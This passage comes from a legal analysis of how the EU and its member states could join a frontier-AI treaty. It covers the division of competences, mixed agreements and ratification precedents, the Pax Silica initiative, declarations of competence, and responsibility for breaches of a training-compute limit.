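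The draft would also affect trade inside the EU. Under Article VI, every transfer of AI chip-making equipment needs the approval of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML would need American and Chinese consent to deliver this equipment to a factory in Dresden. Member states probably could not agree to that without the EU, because the free movement of goods between them is one of the EU's oldest common rules.

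A different problem would arise if only some member states joined. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. That would leave out Austria, Cyprus, Malta and Ireland, a major location for data centres. Under the draft, parties must presume against any sale of AI chips to outsiders, so Germany would have to block chip sales to Ireland that EU law in principle required it to allow.

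The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which the Trump administration later withdrew, imposed stricter chip licensing on Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states than on other EU members. Calcara and Meyers report that EU leaders feared this would harm the single market.

**Research.** Article 4(3) of the TFEU lets the EU run research programmes alongside national ones, so it would be a poor basis for banning any research. The draft bans or controls work on better training methods and more efficient chips, and forbids parties to teach or publish prohibited research.

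Article 114 might also cover a duty to restrict AI research. The EU used it in 2010 for a directive that restricts experiments on animals, including in basic research, partly because different national rules distorted competition between laboratories. A restriction on research in AI companies could rest on similar grounds. A mathematician's unpublished paper on learning algorithms is much harder to treat as a market matter, so the division between the EU and its members is least certain for this duty.

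**Penalties.** Where the EU has harmonised a field, Article 83(2) of the TFEU allows it to set minimum rules on crimes and sentences if these are essential to make its policy work. A common training limit would allow the EU to use this power. Denmark does not take part in such laws, and Ireland may choose whether to. In either case, member states would still handle prosecution. The draft requires penalties that deter, but they need not be criminal. Large administrative fines, which the EU can already impose on AI companies, might be enough for some violations.

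The draft's action against violators starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. The EU adopts most economic sanctions itself, after a unanimous foreign-policy decision. Later steps include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The EU has no forces of its own to carry these out, so it depends on its members' forces.

Article XII also obliges parties not to treat a justified strike by another party as an act of aggression. The EU could not accept that obligation on Estonia's behalf. If someone bombed a data centre in Tallinn, Estonia would have to decide whether it had suffered an armed attack and whether to ask the other member states for the help required by Article 42(7) of the TEU.

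### Narrower treaties

Most governments would prefer a less drastic treaty, and the division of duties between the EU and its members would depend on what it covered. If it covered only the safety of models on the market, with common rules for evaluating them and reporting incidents, the EU could sign it without its members, and probably would have to, because the AI Act already covers most of those matters. Few other places have comparable law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, a group that includes the EU but not the United States or China. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

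Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company management above a computation threshold, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This power to stop a model before it reaches the market goes beyond the AI Act's present rules. But as long as the power applied only to companies, joint signature would probably be optional, and the EU could still sign alone if the Council wanted it to.

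A treaty that combined training limits with inspections would be mixed if inspectors could enter government sites. If it excluded everything that armed forces and intelligence services run, the EU might be able to conclude it alone. Whether the member states must be parties therefore depends more on the defence clause than on the training limit. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would require them as parties if it covered defence ministries, while a far stricter ban, above 10^23, might not if it applied only to companies.

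A treaty on military AI might require human control over nuclear launches, or forbid weapons that choose human targets by themselves. The EU could not take on these main duties because it has no nuclear weapons and no army. At most it could make promises about its own missions and budget. For example, its defence fund is not allowed to pay for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control. The member states would have to sign for all other duties themselves.

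### Does a strong treaty have to be mixed?

The case for a mixed agreement rests on four premises:

1. A treaty strong enough to prevent dangerous training must cover the computers of armed forces and intelligence services.
2. The EU has no power to accept duties for those computers.
3. The same treaty must control chip exports, over which the member states have no power of their own.
4. Europe can accept both kinds of duty only if the EU and its member states both become parties.

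If all four are true, a strong treaty must be mixed.

Any treaty meant to stop state projects as well as commercial ones almost certainly has to cover government computers. Otherwise a company could move a forbidden training run to a defence ministry's data centre, with the ministry as its customer. Europe's military clusters should be included even though Europe as a whole has only about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by a figure that Calcara and Meyers cite. The United States and China would be unlikely to grant Europe an exemption without claiming it for themselves, and their military computers matter a great deal.

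The claim that the EU lacks power over those computers is also sound, though narrower than governments may suggest. Since *La Quadrature du Net*, it covers what states do themselves, not every duty with a security purpose. The Court has never ruled on whether the EU could accept military limits under its foreign and security policy. But the draft's duties on defence sites are too substantial to count as ancillary to a treaty about companies.

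Export control is an exclusive EU competence, so the member states can take on treaty duties in this area only with the EU's permission. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is open only to states, but some of its export rules fell within exclusive EU competence. In 2014 the Council therefore authorised the member states to ratify it "in the interest of" the EU, and they became parties without the EU. They could join the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is also open only to states, in the same way.

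Europe could also divide the duties between several treaties. Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. The EU could then sign a treaty on chips and commercial models, and the member states could sign one on military computing and intelligence. The two treaties would have to enter into force together, or a country might accept the trade benefits of one and stay out of the other.

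The EU's founding treaties contain no procedure by which the members can lend the EU their responsibility for national security. The members would have to amend those treaties, and all 27 would have to ratify the amendment. A strong frontier-AI treaty therefore needs the member states as parties, while the EU's own signature is optional.

The EU still has good reasons to sign. If only the member states were parties, Japan or the United States would have promises on chip exports from 27 governments, none of which can change the EU's export rules alone. The Commission and Parliament, which help make those rules, would have no obligations under the treaty.

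## Signing and ratifying together

If the EU and all 27 member states join a frontier-AI treaty, each of them has to ratify it separately. Member states usually need a vote in parliament to do so, and Belgium's regions and language communities may have to vote as well.

Even a small chance of failure in each country adds up. If each of the 27 member states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98^27, or about 58 per cent. Governments do not decide independently, since they agree on the text together first, but in 2016 the EU twice came close to losing a major agreement, each time because of one member.

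### A Dutch referendum and a Belgian region

The EU and its member states, then 28, signed an association agreement with Ukraine in two stages, in March and June 2014. By early 2016 only the Netherlands had yet to ratify it. The Dutch parliament had approved the agreement, but a new law let 300,000 citizens demand an advisory referendum on it, and Eurosceptic campaigners collected the signatures. On 6 April 2016, about 2.5 million people, 61 per cent of those who voted, rejected an agreement that covered more than 500 million. Turnout was 32 per cent, just above the 30 per cent the law required.

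The Dutch government wanted to ratify anyway, but needed something to show its voters. In December 2016 the EU's heads of state and government adopted a decision stating their understanding that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership or oblige anyone to defend the country. They did not change the agreement itself. The Dutch parliament then approved ratification, and the agreement entered into force on 1 September 2017, almost 17 months after the referendum.

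The trade agreement with Canada, CETA, ran into trouble before it was even signed. Belgium's federal government could not sign it without the consent of the country's regions. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of 3.6 million people, refused. The EU and Canada had to postpone the summit where they had planned to sign.

Belgium's governments settled their differences on 27 October, and the signing took place three days later. In return, Belgium promised to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement's investor tribunals were compatible with EU law, and the Court found in 2019 that they were. If the EU had signed alone, the other governments could have outvoted Belgium in the Council.

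### Applying the EU's part early

Under Article 218(5) TFEU, the EU can avoid much of the delay by provisionally applying all or part of a treaty from signature. In a mixed agreement, the Council should do this only for the parts within EU competence, because it cannot commit the member states in areas of national competence.

Provisional application kept both agreements working. The trade part of the Ukraine agreement had applied since January 2016, and the Dutch referendum did not interrupt it. Most of CETA, but not its investor tribunals, has applied since 21 September 2017.

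Provisional application has no fixed end. In early 2025, more than eight years after CETA was signed, ten member states had still not ratified it. The Cypriot parliament had voted against it in July 2020. The Council had declared in 2016 that provisional application would stop if a member state formally notified it that ratification had failed for good, but the Cypriot government sent no notice, so trade continued on the same terms. This makes mixed agreements less burdensome than they look. It also weakens the democratic case for them, since a national parliament may be voting on provisions that have applied for years and will continue to apply whatever it decides.

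Provisional application would help less with a frontier-AI treaty. The EU could apply limits on companies and controls on chip exports within months of signing, but duties for defence ministries would have to wait for the member states. Military data centres could be used for forbidden training runs in the meantime, so the United States or China might refuse to start restricting its own developers. International law also lets the member states apply their part provisionally if their constitutions permit it, but few governments would admit foreign inspectors to a military site before their parliament had voted.

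### When some members never ratify

The agreements with Ukraine and Canada were bilateral, with the EU and its member states together on one side, and the EU normally concludes such an agreement only after every member state has ratified it. In a multilateral treaty, each party can join when it is ready. The EU ratified the Paris Agreement on climate on 5 October 2016, when only seven of its member states had done so, and the agreement entered into force a month later. A worldwide AI treaty could work the same way, in which case one national parliament would have less power over it than the Dutch and Walloon cases suggest.

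The drawback is that some member states may stay out. Lawyers call the result an incomplete mixed agreement, because the EU is a party but not all of its member states are. The leading example is the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, which the EU signed in June 2017. Several national governments objected to the treaty, often to its use of the word "gender", and the Council of the EU put off concluding it while it waited for the member states to reach a "common accord" to be parties themselves. In 2019 the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether waiting for that accord was lawful.

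In Opinion 1/19, of 6 October 2021, the Court held that the Council may wait for the member states' common accord before concluding a mixed agreement, but may not make that accord a legal requirement. Article 218 lets the Council conclude such a treaty by qualified majority. If every government had to agree first, each would have a veto that the founding treaties do not give it. But the Council has no duty to conclude a treaty by a particular date, so it may continue discussions in the hope of persuading more member states.

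The Council stopped waiting for every member state to ratify the Istanbul Convention, and the EU became a party on 1 October 2023. Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had not ratified by then, though Latvia did so soon afterwards. The EU's commitment covers only matters within its competence, such as asylum, cooperation between criminal courts, and its own staff. Bulgaria could not ratify because its constitutional court had ruled in 2018 that the convention violated the constitution. EU law still requires Bulgaria to respect the part that binds the EU, but Bulgaria has no obligations under the rest.

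If a member state stayed out of a mixed AI treaty, its companies would still have to obey a training limit that the EU had accepted, but its defence ministry would not. Treaty partners could accept that if the country had little military computing, but probably not if it were France. They could make their own ratification, or the treaty's entry into force, depend on certain member states joining, which would restore the veto for those states only.

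### When the Council can leave the members out

The EU avoids all of this if it signs alone. Opinion 2/15, on the Singapore agreement, left doubt about whether it could do so in fields of shared competence, but the COTIF judgment (Case C-600/14) removed that doubt.

Germany brought that case after the Council set the EU's position for a meeting on changes to the convention, including changes to the private law of rail transport contracts. It argued that the EU had not yet legislated on some of these points and so could not take a position on them. The Court dismissed the action. The EU may use a shared competence for the first time by acting internationally, even if it has no internal rules on the subject, provided that a majority in the Council supports it.

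For a treaty that covers only companies, the choice between EU-only and joint signature would depend on votes in the Council. A blocking minority needs at least four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, so France, Germany, Belgium and Austria could form one. If these four insisted on becoming parties themselves, the other 23 governments would probably have to accept a mixed agreement or have none.

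The EU and its partners have learned to put trade terms in a separate agreement that the EU can conclude alone, so that those terms don't have to wait for every member state to ratify. After Opinion 2/15, the EU and Singapore split their deal into a trade agreement and an investment agreement, and signed both in October 2018. The EU concluded the trade agreement alone, and it entered into force in November 2019. The investment agreement needed ratification by every member state and still lacked some ratifications in 2025. With Chile, the EU signed a broad mixed agreement and a separate interim trade agreement, which it concluded alone. The interim agreement has applied since February 2025 and will lapse when the broad one enters into force.

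The Chilean method would suit a frontier-AI treaty better than provisional application. The EU could quickly bring into force a full agreement on companies and chips while the member states ratified a wider text that also covered military computers. Military computers would remain uncovered until that ratification was complete, but treaty partners would have a binding agreement that no single national parliament could end.

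### Pax Silica

Both the EU and some of its members have already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI depends on. Its founding declaration is not a treaty and is not legally binding. Seven countries, none of them in the EU, signed it at the launch in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

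Member states then began to join one by one. Sweden signed on 17 March 2026, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026), and Finland on 16 April. The Commission urged governments to join as a bloc instead, but it needed the Council's permission to negotiate. On 27 March the governments' representatives postponed the decision. Paulic reported in *Semiconductors* that the plan had broad support, but that France would have voted against it because it feared the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests.

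France could not have blocked the decision alone, but the Council usually seeks consensus, and here it waited more than two months. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe but disputed reports that it alone had held up the mandate.

The Commission won the governments over with a written statement, described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It said that the EU's participation would not affect the division of competences or EU rules on export controls and foreign investment, and that it would regularly seek the Council's guidance, including on "any change regarding the substance of the initiative". Some governments had also feared that Washington might play member states off against each other, and the Commission promised to work with the Council to maintain EU unity.

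The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that a senior official had travelled that day to sign. However, The Next Web counted Greece among the earlier signatories, and the Dutch government's notice, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), suggests that its minister signed on 24 June. Portugal followed on 26 June and Italy on 31 July, bringing the total to seven member states besides the EU. Estonia became only an observer, and France stayed out.

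In form this resembles an incomplete mixed agreement. The EU's signature clearly did not replace those of its members, since five of the seven signed on about the same day as the EU or later. The Netherlands had its own reasons to join. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, notes that the Dutch were lobbying Washington that same week against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

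The text created no legal duties, so the signatories did not have to settle which of them had power over what. Under a binding text on the same subjects, Sweden would have needed the EU's permission to make promises about chip exports.

### The November declaration

Within five months the United States proposed a broader text. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reports that EU governments objected to its vague definitions, its use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. Ten countries signed the text on 15 November as the San Francisco Declaration. A photo caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither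 the EU nor any of its member states is on the list.

The signatories agreed to jointly protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and to prevent know-how from leaking, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the fullest account of the terms. "Sensitive technology" includes raw materials and the means of production, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. The US State Department proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding export restrictions.

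The same article cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others, but that is weak evidence that the Europeans did not sign.

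### Texts that Parliament never votes on

The procedure in Article 218 applies only to agreements that bind the EU. Critics object that the Commission can therefore use non-binding texts to make real commitments to foreign governments without Parliament's consent. Members of Parliament complained of this in 2023, when the Commission signed a memorandum on migration with Tunisia.

The Court of Justice has closed part of this gap, but only for the Council. In 2004 it dismissed a French challenge to guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had agreed with the United States, because the parties had not intended them to be binding. It added that the Commission was not entitled to adopt such a text merely because it was non-binding. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland about Swiss payments to newer member states, because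 the Council had not approved the result. The Court held that making the EU's foreign policy is the Council's task.

The Commission answers that it had a Council mandate for the Pax Silica declaration. In its statement to the governments, it wrote that the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU's decision-making and regulatory autonomy intact. If the EU later needed a new law or a binding agreement, the usual procedures would apply, including Parliament's role.

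This is convincing as law but less so as politics. Officials who have promised partners closer cooperation on chips will draft the next proposal with that promise in mind, and Parliament will see it only then. The San Francisco text also shows how quickly a supply-chain initiative can grow to cover ports and digital platforms. The Commission promised the Council a say in such changes, but Agence Europe's account of its statement mentions no similar promise to Parliament.

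A non-binding text could still be useful for frontier AI, perhaps for sharing incident reports while a treaty is being negotiated. It would not support a limit on training, because no government is likely to hold back its own developers in exchange for a promise the other side could legally drop.

### The EU, the member states, or both

Speed is the strongest argument for EU-only participation in a binding treaty. The trade agreement with Japan, which the EU concluded alone, entered into force less than seven months after signature. The EU took longer to ratify the AI convention, about 20 months after signing it, but no national parliament could delay ratification. Once the EU ratifies a treaty, EU law requires all 27 member states to comply, including any that voted against it.

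EU-only participation is also more democratic than its critics suggest. The ministers in the Council answer to their own parliaments, and the European Parliament sometimes rejects agreements. In February 2010 it rejected one that gave the United States access to European bank-transfer data for counter-terrorism, although the Council had already signed it. The main weakness of EU-only participation is that the EU cannot accept duties for its members' armed forces and intelligence services.

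The best argument for mixed participation, in which the EU and its member states both join the treaty, is that it covers everything either can promise. It also has a better claim to legitimacy where the treaty is most intrusive, because most voters would expect their own parliament to decide whether foreign inspectors may enter a military computing centre, and a government that has ratified the treaty cannot later complain that others outvoted it.

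National ratification need not be slow, though delay is the usual objection to it. Seventeen member states ratified the Arms Trade Treaty on a single day, 2 April 2014, after the Council authorised them to join it in March. CETA stalled because many governments and parliaments disliked parts of it, and an AI treaty with military inspections might well be just as unpopular. In that case, the treaty's content would cause the delay, and leaving out the national parliaments would only hide the opposition.

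**Participation by the member states alone** makes the most sense when a small group wants to move early. Sweden joined Pax Silica three months before the EU did. A few countries matter far more than the rest for frontier AI, such as the Netherlands for chip-making machines and France for its developers and nuclear forces. Those two could agree on military computing without waiting for the other 25 member states. Treaty partners would also deal with states that have their own police, courts and armies.

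On chips this route is much weaker, because the member states would be promising export rules that only the EU can change.

EU-only participation is better for a treaty that covers only companies, because the member states' signatures would add little but delay. If the treaty also covers military computers, negotiators could reduce the delay of joint participation by letting it enter into force before all 27 member states have ratified, as long as the few with significant military computing have done so.

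## Telling treaty partners who is bound to what

A country that joins a mixed agreement may face 28 European parties, and it needs to know which of them owes it each duty. It also needs to know who will vote at meetings, so that nobody counts Europe's votes twice. Outsiders can't easily work this out from the EU's founding treaties. Many multilateral treaties therefore contain a regional organisation clause, which lets a body such as the EU become a party and specifies how its votes and duties relate to those of its members. Most of these clauses also require the EU to deposit a declaration of competence, which lists the matters that belong to the EU and those that belong to its member states.

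### What a regional organisation clause contains

A typical recent example is in the agreement on high-seas biodiversity, which a United Nations conference adopted in June 2023. The clause consists of provisions in different parts of the text.

Article 1 defines a "regional economic integration organization" as one made up of sovereign states in a region that have transferred competence to it over matters the agreement covers. The organization's own procedures must also allow it to join. Most international bodies don't qualify, because they coordinate their members but hold no transferred powers. The EU qualifies even though its members have transferred only some of the relevant competences. If a frontier-AI treaty used the same wording, the EU would probably qualify through its powers over chip exports and the AI market.

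Under Article 67 of the high seas agreement, the EU would owe every obligation if it joined without any of its member states. If at least one member state joins too, the EU and its members "shall decide on their respective responsibilities", and they may not exercise the same rights concurrently. Under an AI treaty with this clause, the EU and France could not both demand an inspection of the same American data centre. If the EU joined that treaty alone, it would owe even duties it has no power to carry out, such as opening a defence ministry's computing centre to inspectors. The high seas agreement largely avoids that problem because it does not apply to warships or military aircraft.

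The agreement needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and Article 68 does not count the EU's ratification on top of its members'. If the EU and ten member states ratify, the total is ten. The same rule applies to amendments. By contrast, the EU's ratification counts separately under the Council of Europe's AI convention.

Under Article 64, the EU has as many votes, on matters within its competence, as it has member states that are parties. The EU may not vote if any of those states does, and vice versa. If 20 member states have joined, either the EU or those states can cast 20 votes. Read literally, the rule would give the EU no votes if it joined without any member states, so the 27 votes it wants under the AI convention would depart from the usual practice.

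The EU must declare the extent of its competence when it joins and later inform the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records) of "any relevant modification". Article 67 sets no deadline for this notice and no penalty for failing to give it.

Such clauses are worded generally, but Casteleiro notes in *EU Declarations of Competence to Multilateral Agreements* that negotiators design them with the EU in mind. Hardly any other organisation uses them. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has used them, but it shares the EU's member states and institutions, though it is legally separate. The closest to a real exception is the Common Fund for Commodities, which admits organisations of regional economic integration. The African Union and several other regional bodies belong to it, but without votes.

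### Who votes: the fishing vessels case

Article 64 does not settle who votes when a matter belongs partly to the EU and partly to its members. The European Community joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) alongside its member states in 1991. Before each meeting, the FAO's rules require the European side to indicate who has competence over each agenda item and who will vote on it. Both may speak on a mixed item, but only the voting party's statements count.

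This works only if the Europeans can agree among themselves. In December 1991 the Council and the Commission made an arrangement on voting for mixed items on which they had a common position. The Commission would vote if the main thrust of the item lay within exclusive competence, and otherwise the member states would.

Two years later they disagreed about a planned agreement on fishing vessels on the high seas. The first draft had rules on which ships could fly which flag, a matter for the member states. Negotiators removed those rules in 1993, leaving a text mainly about fishing licences and the conservation of fish stocks, which is an exclusive competence. The member states kept the vote anyway. The FAO received the notice "shared competence — Member State vote", and the member states voted for the agreement on 24 November 1993.

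The Commission sued, and the Council replied that the choice of who votes was a matter of procedure or protocol and changed nobody's powers. The Court of Justice (1996) rejected this in Case C-25/94. Under the FAO's rules a vote indicates who has competence, so it affects who will carry out the agreement and negotiate the next one on the same subject. The Court found that the vote had given other states the wrong impression, and it annulled the Council's decision for breaching the 1991 arrangement. The judgment came more than two years after the vote, and the FAO agreement stood.

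The FAO's method would suit an AI treaty whose parties meet often. At the same meeting, the Commission could vote on chip export rules and the member states on access to military sites. The treaty partners would get an up-to-date answer each time, though it might be wrong, as it was in 1993.

### Why the EU resisted declarations

For a long time, the EU's institutions thought outsiders did not need to know how powers were divided within the EU. In a 1978 ruling on nuclear materials, the Court of Justice held that it was enough to tell the other parties that a division existed, and that its exact nature was a domestic question in which they had "no need to intervene".

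During the 1981 negotiations on the law of the sea, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, proposed that any organisation joining the convention name the specific provisions its powers affected. The European Economic Community strongly opposed this, and the negotiators dropped it (Geerardyn, 2024, *The status of the European Union as a party to international agreements*). The final text requires only a list of "matters".

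The reluctance is understandable, because a declaration forces the EU and its members to settle which powers belong to whom, a question that joint signature lets them leave open. The Commission wants a long list of EU powers and the member governments want a short one. Officials once spent four days and nights on the declaration for one fisheries agreement. According to Casteleiro, the EU has never made a declaration unless the treaty required one.

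The resulting text often protects its drafters' positions and gives outsiders little information. The European Union's (2024) declaration under the high seas agreement describes environmental protection as a shared competence, research as a field where both the EU and its members may act, and the conservation of fish stocks as exclusive to the EU. The rest is mostly qualifications. The extent of the EU's competence "must be assessed" case by case, by comparing the agreement with "the precise provisions of each measure of Union law". For measures the parties adopt later, it will depend on "an internal assessment". Geerardyn compared this text with the Commission's draft of October 2023 and found that the Council had added much of the language protecting the member states.

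Suppose a Spanish research ship plans to collect deep-sea sponges. The agreement requires its parties to ensure that collectors give notice, normally six months ahead. If no notice arrives, Chile might want to know whether Spain or the EU was responsible for ensuring it. The declaration doesn't settle this, because the subject is partly environment and partly research, so Chile would have to ask.

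### The incomplete nuclear declaration

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an organisation that joins to state which articles apply to it and how far its competence extends in the fields they cover. The Commission proposed that Euratom claim competence in the fields of twelve articles. In 1998 the Council cut this to Article 15, on exposure to radiation, and one paragraph of Article 16, on informing the public and neighbouring countries about emergencies. The Council argued that only the member states could regulate the opening and operation of nuclear plants.

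The Commission challenged the declaration in Case C-29/99, and in *Commission v Council* (2002) the Court of Justice first held that EU law required the declaration to be complete. The Council had approved accession without any reservation, so it had to respect the convention's conditions. The institutions also owe each other sincere cooperation, so the Council had to enable the Commission to comply with international law. The judges read the clause as requiring a complete declaration because it existed "in the interest of the other contracting parties".

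The Court then went through the convention article by article. It refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between protecting people from radiation and making its sources safe. The declaration had to cover even Euratom's weak powers. Euratom could not authorise a nuclear plant, but it could require its member states to have a licensing system, so Article 7 on licensing belonged in the declaration. Euratom could only issue recommendations on one type of safety assessment, but the Court held that this counted too. The declaration could leave out the opening articles on aims and definitions because they created no rights or obligations.

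The Court annulled the declaration to the extent that it left out Articles 7, 14 and 17 to 19 and the other two paragraphs of Article 16. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 April 2004 amending Commission Decision 1999/819/Euratom* (2004) replaced the declaration with a corrected text. By then the convention had applied to Euratom for four years, and Euratom's treaty partners had spent that time with an official document that left out most of its relevant powers.

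The corrected text is complete but still not very informative, because it describes Euratom's competence in all these fields as "shared" with the member states. Norway could learn from it that Euratom has some power over reactor licensing, but not that a national regulator decides whether a particular reactor may run.

### How declarations age

Many declarations list the EU laws that show its competence, and these lists go out of date as the EU repeals old laws and passes new ones. Casteleiro found that by 2012 only one of the eleven measures in the declaration to the climate change convention, a directive on speed limiters in vehicles, was still in force, and that none of the laws in the declaration to the desertification convention were. An old list probably understates the EU's powers more often than it overstates them, because the EU usually replaces the laws it repeals and keeps legislating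 in new areas.

Euratom replaced its nuclear declaration in 2004, so Casteleiro's claim that the EU had never updated a declaration was also too strong. Geerardyn adds a second example, the 2006 revision of the declaration to the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals. But both changes came after the Court of Justice had annulled all or part of the original decision. In 2020 the Commission accepted, without being forced to by a judgment, that it had to inform the UN about new EU powers relevant to the convention against corruption.

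Such corrections are still rare. The EU has not changed its law of the sea declaration since 1998. Geerardyn reports that neither the Commission nor the EU's diplomatic service monitors whether declarations are still accurate.

### Has anyone relied on one?

Casteleiro found that, as of 2012, no treaty partner had invoked a declaration of competence and no international court had used one to divide responsibility between the EU and its member states.

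The dispute over the MOX plant, a British nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea, shows how little the declarations mattered outside the EU. Ireland brought an international arbitration against the United Kingdom under the law of the sea convention, and neither government mentioned the EU's declaration in it. The Commission then sued Ireland in the Court of Justice for taking a dispute about EU law to another tribunal. In that case both sides used the declaration to support opposite conclusions, and in 2006 the Court called it "a useful reference base". Casteleiro reasonably doubts that outsiders could understand a text on which Ireland and the Commission disagreed so completely.

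By 2012 one international body, though not a court, had read a declaration closely. The Aarhus Convention gives the public rights in environmental matters, including access to courts. In its declaration, the EU stated that the member states were responsible for access to national courts until the EU legislated on the subject. The convention's Compliance Committee accepted that division in April 2011, when it examined the EU's record. Only weeks earlier, in a case about permits to hunt brown bears in Slovakia, the Court of Justice had passed over the same statement and treated the subject as largely covered by EU law. Casteleiro warns that a member state could be responsible under the declaration for something that it no longer has the power to correct under EU law.

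A 2015 advisory opinion on fishing from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea challenged the finding more strongly. According to Geerardyn, the tribunal linked an organisation's liability to its competence and referred to the EU's exclusive competence, as set out in its declaration. This seems to be the closest any international court has come to using such a declaration. But the tribunal was answering general questions from a West African fisheries commission and did not have to decide whether the EU or a member state had broken a particular obligation. Casteleiro's finding therefore still appears to hold for actual disputes.

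### Five lines for an AI treaty

A frontier-AI treaty could require a shorter and clearer declaration than the ones the EU usually writes. The table gives a hypothetical example, based on how present law divides duties. It also shows what would happen to each line if the EU later adopted a limit on how much computation a company may use for training, or a law requiring commercial data centres to register their AI chips and admit EU inspectors.

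| Line of the declaration | After an EU training limit | After an EU data-centre law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The EU is responsible for the rules on exporting AI chips. | True | True |
| 2. The EU is responsible for the rules on placing general-purpose AI models on the market. | True | True |
| 3. The member states are responsible for limiting the computation that companies use for training. | False | True |
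| 4. The member states are responsible for registering and inspecting commercial data centres. | Partly false if the AI Office may inspect | False |
| 5. The member states are responsible for the computers of their armed forces and intelligence services. | True | True |

Lines 1 and 5 are the most durable because they rest on the founding treaties, which the EU cannot change by passing a law. Line 2 depends on the AI Act and would become false if a later act let national governments set their own rules for these models. Lines 3 and 4 describe powers that the EU shares with its member states but has not yet used in this way, so they would be the first to become outdated. If nobody corrected line 3, Japan might complain to Germany about a training run in Munich even though Germany could no longer set the limit itself.

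The EU could keep these lines from becoming false by adding "until the EU legislates", as it did in the Aarhus declaration. But Japan would then have to follow EU legislation to know what they meant at any given time.

Peter Olson, who has written about mixed agreements from a treaty partner's point of view, wanted an article-by-article analysis of who would perform each obligation. Casteleiro doubts that any fixed document can stay up to date, and wants the EU to promise a prompt, unambiguous answer whenever a treaty partner asks. For most duties in an AI treaty, that promise would be more useful than a list, as long as the treaty set a deadline for the answer.

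It would not work for the challenge inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 24 hours' notice leaves the EU and the member state little time to agree on who should let the inspectors in. But every entry in the draft's register of data centres could name the authority that must give access. For suspected sites not in the register, each member state could name one authority in advance.

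## Who answers for a breach under general international law

Suppose the EU, its 27 member states, Japan and other countries are parties to a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each party must prevent such runs on its territory. The treaty has no rule on how the EU and its members share responsibility for a breach. An EU regulation requires developers to file a plan with the AI Office for every large run, and requires national authorities to inspect the data centres.

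A company from outside the EU rents 1,000 H100 chips in member state A. It files a plan for a run of 9 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit, which should take about ten days. The AI Office checks that the form is complete and accepts it. The company then keeps the chips running for five weeks and reaches 3 × 10^24 operations. The authority in A never visits the site, although a visit in the third week would have shown that the chips were still running. Japan hears about the run from a former employee and has to decide whom to hold responsible.

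### Attribution and breach

A state or an organisation is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Both elements appear in Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). The Commission, a group of legal experts that codifies international law for the United Nations, wrote similar rules for states in 2001. Conduct includes omissions. Damage matters only if the obligation requires it, so Japan would not have to show that the new model had hurt anyone.

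Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or omission as that of a particular state or organisation. A state answers for its organs, such as ministries, courts and inspectorates. It also answers for private parties that exercise public authority under its law, or that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The company in A fits none of these categories. It needed official clearance for its run, but that clearance does not make the run A's act, just as issuing a driving licence does not make a driver's speeding the act of the state.

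However, a state can break a treaty by failing to stop a private person. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, although the attack was not at first Iran's own act. The occupation became Iran's act later, when its leaders endorsed it. The 2011 articles apply the same principle to an organisation that adopts someone else's conduct as its own.

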